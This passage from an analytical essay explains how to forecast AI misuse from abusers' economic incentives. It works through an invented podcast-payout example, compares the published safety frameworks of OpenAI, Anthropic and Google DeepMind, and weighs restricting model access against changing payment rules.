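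Studying observed use means finding out who uses a system, what they do with it and how often. Researchers might worry that terrorists will ask a chatbot for a new chemical weapon, then find that the terrorists use it to plan the logistics of an ordinary attack. Goldstein and Sastry warn that such observations may not apply to later systems, since people's intentions and the technology can change. Knowing people's motives makes it easier to judge which observations will still apply. If people post AI pictures to collect a bonus, for example, a forecaster can expect fewer pictures when the bonus ends.

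### Making a forecast that someone can score

An incentive-based forecast could follow these steps:

1. List the people who might commit the abuse and what each group would gain, including attention, revenge or political influence.
2. Apply the profit formula to each group that wants money, and find the step that limits its profit.
3. Use capability tests to estimate how much AI would reduce the cost of that step, then check whether a different step becomes the limit.
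4. Work out how the abusers would collect the money, who could stop them, and whether that person or company has a reason to.
5. Predict how common the abuse will become before saturation makes it unprofitable for newcomers.
6. Choose indicators to watch, and decide in advance which changes would raise or lower the forecast.
7. State a probability, a date and a rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

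Payout rates and advertising prices are useful indicators because they show what attention is worth before any abuse begins. Prices of illicit services show what people will pay, but a forecaster also needs to know how much people buy. If fake nudes become cheaper and more of them sell, they have probably become easier to make. If prices and sales both fall, customers may have lost interest or found a free tool.

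Tutorials can reveal a new scheme early. The resale price of accounts that qualify for payouts is better evidence that people expect the scheme to make money, because buyers are risking their own. A rising price suggests buyers expect to earn more, or that the platform has made such accounts harder to get.

### An invented example

Suppose a podcast app announces in January 2027 that it will pay shows $2 per 1,000 plays, excluding shows made entirely with AI. A forecaster wants to predict how many of the excluded shows will be collecting the money anyway in December.

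The most likely abusers are people who already run AI video channels. Suppose each show releases 60 episodes a month. If people wrote and recorded them for $15 an episode, a show would cost $900 a month, and few would be profitable. AI reduces this to about $20, with $5 for generating the episodes and $15 for the account and the owner's time.

The main limit is then the number of people willing to listen. If newcomers keep joining until the average show only covers its costs, the number of shows will be the total amount the app pays them divided by the cost of running one:

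| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays of AI shows per month | 5 million | 20 million | 80 million |
| Share of earnings paid before the app catches the show | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Monthly cost per show | $40 | $20 | $10 |
| Total payments per month | $4,000 | $24,000 | $144,000 |
| Number of shows | 100 | 1,200 | 14,400 |

With the middle values, a free AI model would increase the number of shows from 1,200 to 1,600, while halving the payout would reduce it to 600. At the old cost of $900, there would be about 27 shows. AI therefore makes the abuse possible on a large scale, but further price cuts would matter less than the app's payment rules.

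The low and high totals are unlikely because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure of each range, the errors are unrelated, and double the middle value is as likely as half of it. The 80% range for the number of shows is then about 240 to 6,000, and the chance of more than 500 is 76%. The forecaster also thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that the app will cancel the payments before December, which lowers the chance of more than 500 shows to 65%.

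In December, people check a random sample of the shows receiving money and estimate how many of all such shows are AI shows. One way to score the forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if there are more than 500 AI shows and 0 if there aren't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.12 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. It would take dozens of forecasts to tell whether the method beats that, or beats forecasts made from capability tests alone.

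Following a procedure doesn't guarantee accuracy. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, in which most papers' forecasts were right less than half the time. The podcast forecast assumes that people respond sensibly to profits, so it could be much too low if many beginners overestimated what they would earn.

### What developers already consider

AI companies' published safety frameworks for handling dangerous models mostly concern catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025 totalled $20.9 billion, so ordinary fraud falls far below this level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to the company's usage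 rules and research.

When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it decided to handle persuasion outside the framework, by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. But a document that OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet legal requirements does cover harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks already cover more than what a model can do. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools couldn't produce the same result at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of user. Its lower threshold for biological weapons covers models that could help novices with basic relevant training. Anthropic distinguishes people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree from teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs.

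The companies also consider likelihood. OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic publishes a system card on the abilities and safety of each new model it releases, and every three to six months it publishes a broader assessment of the risk that remains after its safeguards. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), frames its arguments in terms of how likely each kind of harm is. All four of its risk ratings were "low" or lower, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). To score such a rating later, readers would need to know what range of probabilities "low" stands for.

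Capability alone can still be enough to trigger stricter safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached its highest threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI didn't wait for evidence that criminals would find this profitable, which was sensible given how much damage such attacks could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

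Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to an economic forecast in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of cyberattacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then used incident records and experts' estimates to find the most difficult steps, and tested an AI model on 50 hacking challenges related to those steps.

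The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection or identification, compared with 30% for writing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. The researchers point out that most evaluations focus on exploiting flaws, even though AI may help attackers more with other steps. Current models are much stronger than this one, so the ranking of steps may have changed.

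The researchers want to turn such results into a score for how much a model reduces attackers' costs. Their main results are success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, so a forecaster would still have to convert them into hours or dollars and estimate attackers' income. Suppose two attacks cost $100 each, and one earns $60 while the other earns $5. If AI halves the cost of both, only the first becomes profitable, though a score based on cost alone would be the same for each.

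| | Types of abuser | Cost to the abuser | Likelihood | Abuser's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Yes, from novices to experts | When deciding whether a danger is new | Yes, with safeguards in place | Not among its criteria |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Yes, by training and resources | Through the budget a team would need | Yes, in its risk reports | Not part of its thresholds |
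| Google DeepMind's cyberattack framework | Yes, from records of real attacks | Yes, this is the main measure | Partly, from how common each attack is | Not part of the proposed score |

Income matters less for the catastrophes that the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks address. Considering it would be more useful in the companies' work on everyday misuse, where they publish evidence mainly as case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, propaganda and surveillance. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common each abuse is.

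Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Abusers may have found cheaper models good enough, which would fit the incentive view. But Anthropic may also have kept them from using the stronger models, or failed to notice when they did.

### When one person is enough

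The strongest reason not to rely on incentives is that one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that person may not want money. Suppose 100 million people can use a model, and one in 50 million is both willing and able to use it for mass murder. A forecaster who predicted that practically nobody would do this would be right for 99.999998% of users, but there would still be two such people on average, and an 86% chance of at least one.

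Someone with no prospect of profit may still do difficult and dangerous work. One example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses this case to question whether a lack of hands-on experience would stop someone from making a biological weapon. The case doesn't settle that question, because chemistry and biology require different skills. WDBO reports that the misuse Anthropic found in 2026 included a request for help with making a virus more harmful.

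OpenAI's framework acknowledges that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. Such harms have no market to study, so uplift trials and other capability tests may be the only way to learn about them in advance.

The tests can also be worth running when an attack is unlikely, because they cost little compared with the possible damage. A $1 million evaluation would be worth its price if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by more than one in 100,000.

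New capabilities can also create markets that a forecaster wouldn't find by studying existing ones. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. But the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent running an attack and changing its plans without human help, which was what made the most dangerous attackers different. A forecaster who considered only the profits from known techniques would have missed this. When a test reveals a new ability, a forecaster should ask who would pay for it or use it to make money, even if nobody sells it yet.

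Incentives are more useful for setting priorities among common abuses. A developer can't investigate every scheme its model makes possible, so it could start with those likely to attract the most offenders and do the most harm to each victim. It would have to estimate harm separately from profit, since abuses such as sexual extortion can badly hurt people who lose little money.

### Changing payments or restricting access

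People who attribute an abuse to capability will usually want to restrict access to the model, while those who attribute it to incentives will want to change the payments. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) consider when restricting access is justified. They divide misuse into a chain of events in which a person obtains the necessary abilities, misuses them and causes harm, and society then responds. Restrictions at the start of the chain tend to block legitimate uses too, because a developer often can't tell what someone will do with an answer, whereas investigators later in the chain can see what the person did.

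They compare the harm that a restriction prevents with the useful activity it blocks:

(misuses ÷ legitimate uses) × (average harm ÷ average benefit) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on misuses ÷ effect on legitimate uses)

If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it. The formula also works for payment rules. Take the earlier example of a check on 15,000 YouTube channels that catches 90% of the 278 slop channels and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If losing payments has the same effect on both kinds, the result is:

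(278 ÷ 14,722) × (90% ÷ 5%) × (average harm ÷ average benefit) = 0.34 × (average harm ÷ average benefit)

The check is therefore worthwhile only if the average slop channel does about three times as much harm as the average legitimate channel does good, so changing payments isn't necessarily the gentler remedy.

Anderljung and Hazell think restricting capabilities makes most sense when the possible harm is great, later measures wouldn't work well, and the restriction would affect few legitimate users. Toxic chemicals are a good example. In 2021, two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it favoured poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 within a few hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Withholding a creator bonus wouldn't prevent a poisoning, but a developer could put such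 a program online behind a filter, keep a record of what people ask for, and let approved researchers see the dangerous results.

Access restrictions are harder to apply to personalised phishing, because a request for a phishing email can look just like a request for a marketing email. A developer that refused both would annoy many honest customers. Spam filters and obstacles to cashing out affect fewer of them. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it.

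Some measures don't fit clearly into either approach. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that social networks could charge a small subscription fee. They count this as restricting a non-AI capability, since propagandists need accounts, but an economist might also recommend it because it would raise the cost of every fake account. An updated version of their paper, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), lists screening DNA orders as another restriction outside AI. Screening could hinder people who want to make a biological weapon, whatever their motive and whichever model they use.

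Governments can also change the incentives of companies that operate between scammers and their victims. American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell note that this gives banks a reason to invest in security. A similar rule could require social networks to repay some of what their users lose to scam advertisements, though it might also lead them to reject honest advertisers who look risky.

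Access restrictions may not last long. Rescorla (2026) argues in the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that nobody can realistically prevent misuse by sophisticated people, because they can download open models and run them without guardrails. The best Chinese models are open and have historically been about six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Rescorla therefore recommends concentrating on the consequences of misuse.

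Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix weaknesses permanently. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for giving defenders the means to find and repair weaknesses before powerful hacking tools become widely available. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, criminals can't use that flaw against them, however good their models become. A delay does less to stop romance scams, because scammers will still be able to find lonely people when it ends. For that kind of abuse, making the money harder to collect is likely to have a more lasting effect.
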